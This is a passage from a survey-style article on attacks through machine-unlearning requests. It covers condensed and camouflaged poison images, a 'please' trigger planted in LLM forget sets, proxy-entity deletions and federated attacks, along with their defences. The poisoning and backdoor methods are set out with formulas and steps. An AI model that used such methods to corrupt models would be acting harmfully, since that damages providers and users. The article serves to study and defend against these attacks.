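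Much of the remaining damage comes from the methods themselves. Deleting 25 sevens is an ordinary request, yet it lowered accuracy by 8 points with one method and 15 with the other. Retraining lowered it by at most half a point in each of the four cases. Jasiorski and colleagues chose settings by hand that were strong enough to have a measurable effect without making the model collapse, so gentler settings would presumably have reduced accuracy less and removed less of the data.

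Huang and colleagues also tested random selections against exact unlearning, with 500 draws at each request size. The pattern reversed, with larger requests doing more harm, though they write that the vulnerability only "slightly increases". A retrained model depends on the images that remain, not on the gradients of the deleted ones, and deleting ten images out of 50,000 leaves almost all of the training data. Some of the spread across the 500 results must also come from randomness in training, so even a small gap between the worst and the average selection overstates the effect of which images were deleted.

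### Contributing data in order to withdraw it

An attacker who acts before training can make special images for the attack instead of choosing from ordinary photographs. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a user who contributes such images, lets the developer train on them, and later asks for their deletion. They call this the unlearning usability attack. The provider in their setting checks each upload against hashes of the training data and rejects any that doesn't match, but the attacker's upload always matches because the developer trained on those images.

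The attacker makes the images by dataset condensation, a technique for packing the information in a large dataset into a few synthetic samples. Suppose the attacker has a collection of real images $x_1,\dots,x_T$ from one class and wants a few synthetic ones, $m_1,\dots,m_M$, to stand in for them. A network $\varphi_\theta$ turns each image into an embedding. The attacker adjusts the pixels of the synthetic images to minimise

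$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varphi_\theta(x_i)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\varphi_\theta(m_j)\right\|^2$$

The expression compares the average embedding of the real images with that of the synthetic ones. The expectation runs over many settings of the network's parameters, so the match doesn't depend on any one network. The attacker also applies the same random crops and rotations to both sets during the search. The resulting handful of synthetic images has roughly the same average embedding as thousands of real ones. The attacker can do all this without access to the provider's model or knowledge of its unlearning method.

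The attack does require images like those in the training set, and Ma and colleagues consider three levels of attacker knowledge. In the first, which they include mainly to find the attack's upper limit, a dishonest developer gives the attacker the entire training set. In the second, other contributors share their images, so the attacker sees between 1% and 10% of the data. In the third, the attacker sees nobody else's data and condenses a different dataset on a similar subject.

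For CIFAR-10, the attacker contributed 100 condensed images, ten per class, which made up 0.2% of the training data. Before deletion, the ResNet-18 trained on the full-knowledge version classified 89.5% of test images correctly. Ma and colleagues tested gradient ascent, Warnecke and colleagues' first-order and second-order updates, and amnesiac unlearning. In this last method, the developer records the parameter change made by each training batch, and the provider later subtracts the changes from batches that contained the deleted samples.

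| CIFAR-10 test accuracy after deleting 0.2% of the data | Amnesiac | Gradient ascent | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 86.0% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 89.6% |
| Images condensed from the whole training set | 10.3% | 69.8% | 67.4% | 57.5% |
| Images condensed from 10% of it | 10.0% | 70.8% | 68.5% | 64.3% |
| Images condensed from 2% of it | 10.2% | 77.8% | 74.8% | 77.6% |

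An attacker who had seen a tenth of the data did nearly as much harm as one who had seen all of it. Even an attacker who had seen only 2%, or 1,000 images, lowered accuracy by at least 11 points. The attack also worked when the attacker condensed the images with one kind of network and the provider used another. Accuracy fell by at least 22 points for every pairing of three architectures.

The 10.3% accuracy for amnesiac unlearning is no better than guessing. Ma and colleagues do not let the server repair the model by training on other users' data, because they think reusing people's data for every request raises privacy concerns. Some further training on the retain set would probably recover much of the lost accuracy, so the collapse applies to a provider that has ruled this out.

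Results for the attacker with no knowledge are mixed. Ma and colleagues condensed MNIST digits to attack a model trained on MNIST-M, a version of MNIST with natural scenes behind the digits. Withdrawing 0.33% of the data lowered accuracy by 24 to 29 points more than an ordinary deletion under the gradient-based methods, and by 12 points more under amnesiac unlearning. They also condensed CIFAR-10 images to attack a model trained on matching classes from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With 1% of the data, accuracy fell only 5 to 6 points more than with ordinary images under gradient ascent and the first-order update. The reported accuracies are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests a test set of about 300 images, so each of these extra losses amounts to fewer than 20 more misclassified images.

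#### Why retraining should largely escape

Ma and colleagues attribute the harm to the amount of information in the condensed images. They argue that the model learned a lot from these images, so it loses a lot when it unlearns them. Their own control experiment fits this explanation poorly. A CIFAR-10 model trained without the condensed images reached 89.7% accuracy on the test set, slightly above the 89.5% of the model trained with them. The model could learn the same information just as well from the ordinary images that the condensed images summarise.

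Those ordinary images are still in the retain set after the attacker withdraws. A provider that retrained would therefore get a model much like the one in the control experiment, with about 89.7% accuracy. Ma and colleagues did not test the attack against retraining, and they list exact unlearning as a method the attack cannot affect.

The position of the condensed images better explains the damage. Dolgova and Stich found that unlearning a sample does the most harm to the samples that resemble it. An ordinary photograph of a truck closely resembles only some trucks, but a condensed image sits near the average of all of them, so an update that makes the model worse at recognising it should make the model worse at trucks in general. The approximate methods don't account for the thousands of other images that support the same knowledge. Ma and colleagues come close to this explanation when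 they note that the condensed images lie near the centres of the data distribution.

Four automatic detectors run before training flagged none of the condensed images, though they found between 57% and 100% of the samples from three well-known backdoor attacks. This is unsurprising, since such detectors look for data that would make the trained model misbehave, and the condensed images are harmless until someone deletes them. Ma and colleagues tested only software, so it is unclear whether a person reviewing the contributions would notice synthetic images among the photographs.

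### Withdrawing data that was hiding something

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes camouflaged poisoning, an attack that retraining does not prevent. The attacker contributes poison images, which train the model to misclassify one particular target image, and camouflage images, which train it to classify that target correctly. The two groups cancel out, so the provider finds nothing wrong when it tests the model trained on both. When the attacker has the camouflage images deleted, the provider retrains on the remaining data, which includes the poison, and the new model misclassifies the target.

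To make the poison, the attacker starts from ordinary images of the wrong class and changes each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The images keep their correct labels. The attacker looks for changes $\Delta_i$ such that

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla\ell\big((x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i),\theta\big)\;\approx\;\nabla\ell\big((x_{\text{target}},\,y_{\text{wrong}}),\theta\big)$$

where $P$ is the number of poison images. The right-hand side is the gradient that would train the model to give the target the wrong label. If the two sides point the same way, ordinary training on the poison images has that effect too, although the target itself is nowhere in the training set. The attacker then makes the camouflage by the same procedure, starting from images of the target's true class and using the correct label on the right-hand side.

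Di and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with poison and camouflage each equal to 0.6% of the training data, and made five attempts on each of six networks. The full attack succeeded if the network gave the correct answer before the withdrawal and the wrong one after it. This happened four times on VGG-11, three times each on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, twice on ResNet-34, and once each on ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. An attacker who can rehearse doesn't need a high success rate, because, as Di and colleagues point out, ten local attempts would raise a 20% chance of success to about 90%.

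Di and colleagues give the example of a platform that filters images automatically. An attacker prepares the system to pass one compromising picture of a politician as "safe", then withdraws the camouflage shortly before an election. An ordinary poisoner can't choose the timing, because the poison takes effect as soon as the developer deploys the model.

This harm differs from over-unlearning. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one image but otherwise stay accurate, since a visible drop in accuracy would prompt an investigation. On ResNet-18, accuracy was 81.8% with the camouflage in place and 81.9% after its withdrawal. Accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points on ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, but the attack mostly failed on those networks. A provider that monitored accuracy class by class would still miss the change, because a single CIFAR-10 test image affects its class's accuracy by only 0.1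 percentage points.

The unlearning has also worked correctly. The provider now has the model it would have obtained by training without the withdrawn images, and that model is bad because the remaining data are poisoned. Exact unlearning does not protect against poison already in the retain set.

Di and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could use the same trick to lower accuracy in general, but their results for several targets suggest that it would be hard. With poison and camouflage each at 1% of the data, the poison succeeded for 70% of targets when there were two targets and for 21% when there were ten. Each target needs its own share of the poison, and a general loss of accuracy would require thousands of targets. They also tried amnesiac unlearning, where the poison succeeded in 40% of attempts. Accuracy was between 72% and 77%, compared with 91.3% for a clean model, but it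 was no higher before the camouflage was withdrawn than after, so activating the poison can't explain the gap.

The attacker in these experiments needs gradients from a trained model, which in practice means knowing much of the training data, but later attacks need less. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker prepares both groups of images without any access to the provider's model. The images create a backdoor triggered by a chosen pattern, and the camouflage keeps it inactive until the withdrawal. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the images must also have correct labels, and the attacker rehearses both training and unlearning on substitute models. The attack in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) doesn't require the user to withdraw doctored images. The attacker plants the pattern in two classes, so that the model gets conflicting signals about it. A request to unlearn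 clean images from one of those classes then removes one of the signals and leaves the backdoor working. All three attacks are designed to cause chosen errors without reducing ordinary accuracy.

### How much data can a retrained model lose?

The simplest way to harm a model with genuine deletion requests is to make many of them. Jasiorski and colleagues deleted 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the training data at random from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AFHQ. The retrained models lost negligible accuracy even at 30%, but SISA's accuracy, with three shards of five slices each, fell steadily as the deletions grew. SISA is also an exact unlearning method, but each of its models starts with only a third of the data, so deletions reduce its accuracy more.

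The approximate methods did worse. Influence Unlearning's accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.8% after a 5% deletion to 94.1% after a 30% deletion. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy ranged from 16% to 94% depending on the settings, and the lowest figure came from one of the smallest deletions. Fisher unlearning reduced every model to guessing, or close to it, after a deletion of only 5%. Jasiorski and colleagues applied it in a series of small batches with no repair step, so each batch added more noise, and the loss of accuracy reflects that procedure more than the amount of data deleted.

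Retraining did so well partly because MNIST is easy and the networks for CIFAR-10 and AFHQ had already been trained on other images. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, half the usual number. When they deleted 9,000 of those images at random (36%) and retrained, accuracy fell by more than 4 points, to 83.2%.

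Jasiorski and colleagues concluded that retraining resists an attacker who knows nothing about the training data, and found it hard to say how it would fare against a better-informed one. Cianfarani and Cohen tested such an attacker, who sees the whole training set and deletes the most valuable images first. They measured value by the Shapley value, which comes from game theory:

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S}\frac{h(S\cup\{j\})-h(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

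Here $h(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained on the set $S$, and the sum runs over every set of training samples that leaves out sample $j$. The formula gives the average gain in accuracy from adding sample $j$. Nobody can train a model on every subset of 25,000 images, so Cianfarani and Cohen computed the values for a simpler classifier, which labels an image by its ten nearest neighbours among the network's embeddings.

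| Order in which the attacker deletes 9,000 of 25,000 images | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 83.2% |
| By Shapley value, ranked once at the start | 81.6% |
| By Shapley value, ranked again after every 1,000 deletions | 62.7% |

Deleting images according to a ranking computed only once lowered accuracy barely more than deleting them at random. The likely reason is that two near-identical photographs give the model much the same information, so neither ranks as valuable until the other is deleted. Updating the ranking as images were deleted accounted for this and lowered accuracy by another 19 points.

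Cianfarani and Cohen prove that processing all requests together, so that nobody can react to the updated model, would not protect a provider against an attacker who knows the training data. With retraining, the final model depends only on which samples remain, not on the order of the requests. The best possible attacker can therefore work out the most damaging set of 9,000 deletions in advance and submit it all at once. The attacker in the last row of the table could do the same by rehearsing the deletions on their own computer.

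The 62.7% is less alarming because a simpler attack, without Shapley values, could do about as much damage. Each class had about 2,500 images, so 9,000 deletions could remove three of the ten classes entirely. The retrained model would get every image of those classes wrong and score about 62%. Cianfarani and Cohen report only overall accuracy, so their attacker may have been doing something similar.

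An attacker who doesn't know the other training data is much weaker. Cianfarani and Cohen simulated such an attacker, who estimated the value of each image using separate data from the same source. This attacker did less harm than random deletion. They attribute this to noise in the estimates, since earlier work suggests the approach can do more harm than random deletion.

Their theoretical model gives a sense of how much an attacker gains from knowing the sizes of the groups that make up the population. The learner memorises the correct label for every group it has seen and guesses on the rest, with a 50% chance of being right. Accuracy falls only when all of a group's samples are deleted. Suppose there are two equally frequent groups and the attacker can delete half the expected number of samples, so that each group is about equally likely to be small enough to delete or too large. An attacker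 who doesn't know the sizes succeeds half the time, while one who knows them fails only if both groups are too large, and so succeeds three times in four. Success makes the model guess on half the population, which raises its error by 25 percentage points. The average gain is therefore 12.5 points for the uninformed attacker and 18.75 for the informed one, or 50% more. A guild of authors who pool what they know about a training set would have this advantage over authors who act alone.

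The same model also indicates why small requests do little harm under retraining. A group that makes up 1% of the population has, on average, 1% of the training samples, and deleting them raises the error by about half a percentage point. The damage is roughly proportional to the amount of data deleted, whereas under gradient ascent deleting ten images can do disproportionate damage. The exceptions are groups that are much rarer in the training data than among the trained model's users. A few people could withdraw all the training data about such a group, and the retrained model would then have learned nothing about it.

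Cianfarani and Cohen repeated the deletions with SCRUB, an approximate method that trains the new model to imitate the original except on the forget set. SCRUB preserved accuracy better than retraining did, with little or no loss even after 9,000 deletions ranked by Shapley value. A model that imitates the original can keep knowledge that the remaining data would no longer support, so some of SCRUB's advantage may come from forgetting less than retraining does. Random relabelling, which had resisted Hu and colleagues' altered images fairly well, gave roughly the same pattern of losses as retraining.

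Cianfarani and Cohen used one network and one dataset, and their provider didn't try to replace the deleted data. A real provider could collect new images of the same kind, or keep similar ones in reserve, as Jasiorski and colleagues propose under the name "healing". To do lasting damage to a retrained model, an attacker would then have to withdraw data that the provider couldn't easily replace.

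## Does the threat extend beyond image classifiers?

Retraining limits much of the damage described so far, but providers of large language models can rarely afford it, so removing anything from these models depends almost entirely on approximate unlearning. Researchers have since used deletion requests to damage language models in several ways. Some of these attacks make the model worse at nearly everything, and others spoil its answers on one chosen subject.

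A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ is

$$\ell = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

so gradient ascent on a text makes each of its tokens less likely to follow the ones before it.

Deletion requests also differ between the two settings. The user of an image service withdraws photographs that they supplied, while a person who writes to the provider of a language model may want the model to forget a name, a fact or a whole book, and may never have supplied any data. The provider often can't identify the matching training data, because the same fact can appear in many documents in different words. Most studies therefore use a forget set of passages or question-and-answer pairs that express the unwanted knowledge. Comparing file hashes would stop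 Huang and colleagues' altered images, but it can't separate honest from malicious requests here, because even an honest forget set doesn't have to match any training document.

Damage to a language model can also take more forms than a wrong label. The model may make false statements, answer "I don't know" to questions it could answer before, comply with a request it used to refuse, or lose a general ability such as arithmetic. Some of this damage happens even when the deletion requests are honest. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reports that gradient ascent is especially prone to removing too much, and that every unlearning objective it examined reduced the model's overall performance.

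### Common words in the forget set

The closest counterpart to Hu and colleagues' attack is in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025). The attacker submits an ordinary forget set but adds the word "please" to about a third of the questions. After the provider unlearns this set, the model answers badly whenever anyone says "please". The attacker doesn't need to query the model or know how the provider unlearns.

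The attack exploits two weaknesses. The first, found in earlier research, is that the forgotten material often becomes a cue for an unlearned model to fail to answer. If a message asks about a forgotten book and also where the Eiffel Tower is, the model may fail on both questions. The second is that gradient ascent doesn't separate the words that carry the fact to be forgotten from the words around them. When it makes a book's title less likely to follow "The author of", those ordinary words become part of the cue because they are the only ones before the title.

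Ren and colleagues tested the attack on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They first trained each model on all the authors and then had it forget 5% or 10% of them. The added words made up about 2% of the forget set. They tried three unlearning methods:

- gradient ascent with the retain-set loss
- negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler form of gradient ascent whose push on an answer weakens as the answer becomes less likely than it was in the original model
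- training the model to reply "I don't know"

The scores below are ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that the model produces in the right order. Each is an average over three sets of questions that the model should still be able to answer, covering the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world knowledge. Before unlearning, LLaMA scored 0.940 on the plain questions and Mistral scored 0.680.

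| After forgetting 10% of the authors | Plain questions, honest request | Plain questions, altered request | Questions with "please", honest request | Questions with "please", altered request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, gradient ascent with retain-set loss | 0.702 | 0.752 | 0.683 | 0.160 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.732 | 0.217 |
| LLaMA, "I don't know" | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.496 | 0.164 |
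| Mistral, gradient ascent with retain-set loss | 0.426 | 0.378 | 0.405 | 0.056 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.556 | 0.012 |
| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.499 | 0.515 | 0.437 | 0.192 |

Performance fell at least as much on questions about real authors and world knowledge as on those about invented authors, but only when the question contained the trigger word. A provider that tested LLaMA on questions without it would find that the model did slightly better than after an honest request. Honest requests also lowered LLaMA's score, from 0.940 to between 0.549 and 0.734, so a provider used to such losses would have even less reason to suspect an attack.

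The retain-set loss should protect ordinary words, because they occur in the retain set too, but Ren and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this for the words an attacker picks. If "please" occurs in the forget set and rarely in the retain set, it is an excellent cue for distinguishing the two. A provider could add "please" to its own questions, but it would have to guess which word the next attacker will use.

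Their remedy, scope-aware unlearning, requires no such guessing. During unlearning, the provider joins a question from the forget set to one from the retain set and trains the model to answer the retain-set question correctly. The model learns that a cue for forgetting applies only to the question it belongs to. This worked well on LLaMA. With the retain-set method and 10% of the authors forgotten, the score on questions with "please" rose from 0.160 to 0.684, the same as after an honest request. The score on the forgotten authors also rose, from 0.008 to 0.199, so some of the deleted material came back. Mistral recovered much less. Under NPO, its score on questions with "please" rose from 0.012 to 0.198, compared with 0.556 after an honest request, and its score on plain questions fell from 0.584 to 0.438.

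Filtering out suspicious samples was less effective, because polite questions are not unusual. When Ren and colleagues discarded the highest-loss third of the forget set, LLaMA's average score on questions with "please" was still only 0.336.

### Asking a model to forget what it never learned

A forget set can do harm even if no one has tampered with it. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider a person who discovers that a model can reveal some of their personal details and asks for all their details to be removed. The person can list the details but can't see which ones the model has memorised, so the list will probably omit some that it has and include others that it hasn't.

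To reproduce this, Kim and colleagues took 20 of TOFU's invented authors and 15 questions about each. The model had learned the answers to ten of the 15 questions for each author. One request covered five of those ten, and the other added the five questions that the model had not been trained on. They ran plain gradient ascent for 60 steps on each request, using LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as the base model.

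| | Before unlearning | Request for learned facts only | Request that adds never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other authors, probability of the correct answer | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Other authors, ROUGE-L | 0.991 | 0.640 | 0.609 |
| Requested facts the model knew, probability | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Requested facts the model knew, ROUGE-L | 0.990 | 0.424 | 0.402 |

The added questions hardly improved the forgetting, but they lowered the probability the model gave to correct answers about other authors by another 25 points. The effect on the text it generated was smaller. ROUGE-L differed by 11 points after 24 steps and by only 3 after 60, by which time both models were badly damaged. The second request was also twice as long, and the experiment has no control that adds the same number of questions the model did know.

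Requests to unlearn facts that the model never learned are dangerous because they produce large gradients. As in an image classifier, the gradient for the correct token's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is that token's probability, so it is small for an answer the model has learned and close to 1 for a very unlikely one. In ordinary training, large gradients are useful because the model has much to learn from improbable answers, and they shrink as it learns. Gradient ascent reverses the gradient's direction but keeps its size, so it pushes hardest on the answers the model is already least likely to give, and the push doesn't weaken as they become even less likely. NPO's damping doesn't protect the model at the start, because it compares each answer's probability with the original model's, which was already low for these facts.

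A large gradient harms other knowledge only if it points in a direction that matters there. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on the retain set changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_r \approx \eta\,\langle g_f, g_r\rangle$$

where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the loss on the forget set and the retain set. Kim and colleagues split $g_f$ into the part from learned facts and the part from never-learned ones, and found that the second overlapped with $g_r$ far more throughout the run. Their explanation is that the gradient for a memorised fact is fairly specific to that fact, while the gradient for an unknown one has no memory to act on and changes what the model uses for everything else.

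Larger forget sets followed the same pattern. In one set, the questions came from a language model's free recall, and 91% of them concerned things the target model had not learned. The cosine similarity between this set's gradient and the retain set's was 0.84, and the retain-set loss rose by 3.53. In a set built from the target model's own answers, the share was 54%, the similarity was 0.28, and the loss rose by 0.11. A third set fell between these two on all three measures, which fits the pattern but doesn't prove it, because the three sets also differ in other ways.

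Kim and colleagues treat this damage as accidental, but it would also make a very simple attack. The authors in TOFU are fictitious, so for the model, a fact it never learned is no different from an invented one. A malicious user could pad a deletion request with invented details about themselves. Kim and colleagues and *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) both propose having the provider build the forget set, which would stop users from choosing its contents.

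In image classifiers, the data most similar to the forget set suffer most, but that didn't happen here. The request left out some learned facts about the same 20 authors, and these fared about as badly as facts about other authors (0.631 against 0.640 on ROUGE-L). The model had become worse at answering questions about authors in general, not just about these 20.

### A stream of requests

Unlearning experiments usually process one request, but a provider would receive them continually. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) sent up to 300 successive requests to several language models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The data was a synthetic mix of personal information, copyrighted text and harmful content. They first trained each model on all of it, and used a model trained only on the retain set as the baseline.

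MMLU below is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems in words.

| After 300 requests | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-14B, MMLU | Qwen3-14B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the retain set only | 66.0% | 58.8% | 80.0% | 84.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4% | 0.0% | 45.3% | 0.0% |
| Random relabelling | 24.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 0.0% |
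| Gradient ascent with retain-set loss | 62.2% | 47.1% | 72.4% | 69.3% |
| NPO | 58.4% | 50.8% | 72.1% | 57.9% |
| FIT | 65.6% | 57.0% | 79.2% | 74.3% |

Two methods destroyed Llama's general ability, even though none of the requests involved mathematics or academic subjects. One of them, random relabelling, had performed fairly well when Hu and colleagues used it on image classifiers. Performance can also collapse early. Under gradient ascent, Llama had lost all measured performance on the retain set by the 60th request, and Qwen had by the 180th.

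Xu and colleagues count the damage from large numbers of deletion requests among the security risks, and compare it to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by flooding it with traffic. But they used ordinary requests and did not compare malicious requests with honest ones. The damage is collateral forgetting on a large scale. An attacker could cause it just by sending enough requests, but a provider using gradient ascent would cause the same damage more slowly without an attacker. Limiting how many requests each user can make would only delay the problem.

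They attribute the collapse partly to overlap between requests. Separate texts share many ordinary words and phrases, so each new request lowers the probability of those words again, until the model can hardly produce them. This resembles the "please" attack, except that no attacker chooses the word. They also attribute the collapse to instability from applying the same method repeatedly and to the gradual drift of the parameters from their original values.

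FIT, the method that they propose, has a step for each cause:

1. It drops passages that closely resemble earlier requests, unless leaving them out would noticeably change the model's loss on the request. The exception matters because two sentences can be nearly identical and name different people.
2. It measures how sensitive the loss is to the request's text, and uses a gentler unlearning method where the sensitivity is high.
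3. It switches off each layer of the network in turn to see how much the loss on the request changes, then updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most.

The second step mattered most. Without it, Llama's GSM8K score after 300 requests was 14.1%, compared with about 55% when either of the other steps was missing. Even with FIT, Qwen lost more than ten points on GSM8K, and a rival method, ALKN, did about as well on that test with both models. The harm can also shrink as requests continue. Gradient ascent with the retain-set loss left Llama with almost no performance on the retain set after 60 requests, but by the 300th it had recovered to roughly half of the comparison model's level, presumably because each request brought more training on retained data.

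### Wrong answers with convincing reasoning

The attacks described so far cause a broad loss of ability, but an attacker may prefer a model that works normally except on a few chosen inputs. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* explores this kind of attack on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The aim is to produce a wrong answer with reasoning that supports it, because a reader would soon notice reasoning that pointed to a different answer.

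In the white-box version, the attacker knows the model and its training data. They write the output they want for each target, such as reasoning that a hostile film review is favourable and then the answer "positive". Then they look for training samples whose unlearning would move the parameters in a direction that makes this output more likely. Di and colleagues used the same gradient matching to make their poison images. Reasoning can run to hundreds of tokens, which dilutes the signal, so the attacker also gives extra weight to a few influential words such as "excellent".

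In a stronger version, the attacker appends a 20-token string to every sample and optimises the string as well, so the request contains altered data instead of genuine data.

The main experiments used two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained to judge sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset). The provider unlearned between 1% and 5% of the training data by gradient ascent. An attack on a review succeeded only if the final answer was wrong and another language model, GPT-5-mini, rated the reasoning as consistent with that answer. Genuine and altered requests both succeeded more often than their random controls at every size, and altered requests succeeded more often than genuine ones. In one case with 5% of the data, the optimised string succeeded three times as often as a random string of the same length on the same samples. This is a good control because it separates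 the effect of optimisation from the effect of adding nonsense to a request. But there were only 20 target reviews, so each one counts for five percentage points, and 5% of the training data is a lot for one user to withdraw.

In the black-box version, the attacker prepared the request on a substitute model trained on Twitter messages and submitted it to a model trained on film reviews. The transfer scores, 0.85 and 0.94 for two pairs of models, are relative to the highest success rate in the comparison, so they show that the attack transferred nearly as well as in the best case, but not how often it worked. The submitted messages weren't in the target's training data, so this version works only if the provider doesn't check whether they were.

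A variant of the attack leaves the answers correct and damages only the reasoning. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, unlearning 2% of the data reduced the overlap in wording between the model's reasoning and the reference by 40%, and unlearning 10% reduced it by 70%. This overlap is a rough measure, since the wording can change a lot while the reasoning stays sound.

### Damaging something the request does not name

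The most indirect attack uses ordinary, unaltered deletion requests. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants a model to lose its knowledge of a company, a medical term or a social group but has no right to request that. The attacker instead asks the provider to delete permitted entities, called proxies, that the model represents in a similar way to the target. The provider deletes the proxies and confirms that they are gone, but doesn't notice that the model has also lost its knowledge of the target.

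This is possible because a network has to represent more things than it has dimensions, so it stores many of them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. An update that changes one entity's representation also changes any representations that overlap with it.

To find proxies, the attacker asks the model a few standard questions about each entity and records the vector that each layer computes at the entity's name. The vectors for different entities point in roughly the same direction, so the attacker rescales them to remove what they have in common. Two entities count as overlapping if the cosine similarity of their rescaled vectors is at least 0.9 in some layer. The attacker discards pairs that overlap in only one or two layers, since that may be chance. The attacker also discards entities that overlap with almost all others, since deleting those would damage the model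 generally and reveal the attack.

Li and colleagues let the attacker choose from 100,000 entities in Wikidata, a public database, and took their targets from three collections covering general facts, medical terms and social groups. A separate language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows how far that grade fell under gradient ascent. The last column shows the results of a control, which was a request of the same size for randomly chosen entities.

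| | Target, after deleting proxies | Unrelated entities, after deleting proxies | Target, after deleting random entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, general facts | 0.344 | 0.172 | 0.023 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, medical terms | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, social groups | 0.569 | 0.093 | 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, general facts | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.043 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medical terms | 0.242 | 0.050 | 0.072 |
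| Qwen-2.5-7B, social groups | 0.276 | 0.054 | 0.063 |

The errors are targeted, though less precisely for general facts, where unrelated entities lost about half as much as the targets. The control is good evidence that the choice of proxies matters, but Li and colleagues note that its main limitation is that they matched the two requests by size, not by how thoroughly the model forgot them.

In one example, where the target was Nintendo, the attacked model repeated the same word over and over when asked what Nintendo was. The original model had refused to describe Nintendo as a medical technology company, but the attacked model did so and cited the Wii Balance Board as support. For other targets, it fluently described something else, which a casual reader could easily believe.

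These figures are for an attacker with white-box access. A black-box attacker instead chooses proxies using a different model from the same family. Using Qwen-2.5-3B to attack Qwen-2.5-7B lowered the target's grade by 0.09 to 0.17, and using Qwen-2.5-14B lowered it by 0.15 to 0.29, close to the white-box results. Qwen's weights are public, so an attacker could easily do this. A company that had released no related model would be harder to attack this way. Li and colleagues did not test transfer between families.

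How realistic the threat is depends mostly on what users may ask to have deleted. Few people could plausibly request the deletion of arbitrary entries from a list of 100,000, and an attacker with a particular target may find no proxy for it. The method found proxies for 63 social groups and 273 medical terms when it could choose from 10,000 entities, and for 86 and 1,069 when it could choose from 100,000. The damage also depends on the number of proxies. On LLaMA, one proxy lowered the grade for a social group by 0.117, and sixteen lowered it by 0.417. Honest users could also cause the same damage by accident if they requested the wrong combination of deletions. Their requests would not reveal it, because the proxies shared almost no wording with their targets and were only moderately similar in meaning.

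Gentler unlearning doesn't help, because the target and the proxies deteriorate together. Li and colleagues instead have the provider keep a list of entities to protect, check each deletion request for overlap with the list, and, after unlearning, retrain the model on the affected entities while suppressing the deleted ones. For social groups on LLaMA, this raised the target's grade from 0.281 to 0.781 and the deleted entities' grade only from 0.382 to 0.460. It worked less well for general facts under NPO. Unlearning had lowered the deleted entities' grade from 0.830 to 0.294, and the repair raised it back to 0.585, undoing more than half of the deletion.

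### Federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations or devices, called clients, train a model together without pooling their data. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes to a server, which combines them into a shared model. When a client asks to have data removed, the server again has to rely on what the client sends, because it never received the data.

*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of competing banks that share a credit-rating model. One bank wants the model to give a low rating to a particular customer of another bank. It uses influence functions to find which of its own training samples most affect that customer's rating. Unlearning these samples unchanged has little effect, because the other banks' data support the same prediction. So the bank changes the samples' features to resemble the customer's and asks for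 the altered features to be unlearned. It doesn't change the labels, because a server could easily detect that.

On three datasets, the attack made the model misclassify its target up to 80% of the time, with only 0.3% malicious requests. The attacker wants predictions for everyone else to stay the same. Chen and colleagues describe the attacker's access as black-box, but it is less restricted than that of a customer who can only send queries. Every client in their system downloads the shared model to train it, and influence functions require gradients from such a model.

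The malicious updates were much larger than honest ones in the first rounds, so the server can look for unusually large updates and scale them down. Harmful requests also tend to produce large gradients in image classifiers and language models. An attacker who knew about the check could presumably send smaller updates and accept a weaker effect.

Other federated attacks have different aims. In *Data Duplication* (2025), a malicious client copies other participants' data and then asks the server to remove its whole contribution, to compromise the shared model more generally. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025), the server tries to remove the influence of clients it has caught poisoning the model, while malicious clients send updates designed to preserve that influence, so the model forgets too little, which is the opposite of over-unlearning.

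## How can a provider protect its model?

An altered request is easiest to stop before it changes the model, and the simplest way is to check that the uploaded file is one the developer trained on. A request that uses genuine training data always passes that check, so the provider has to protect against it at a later stage.

### Exact hashes

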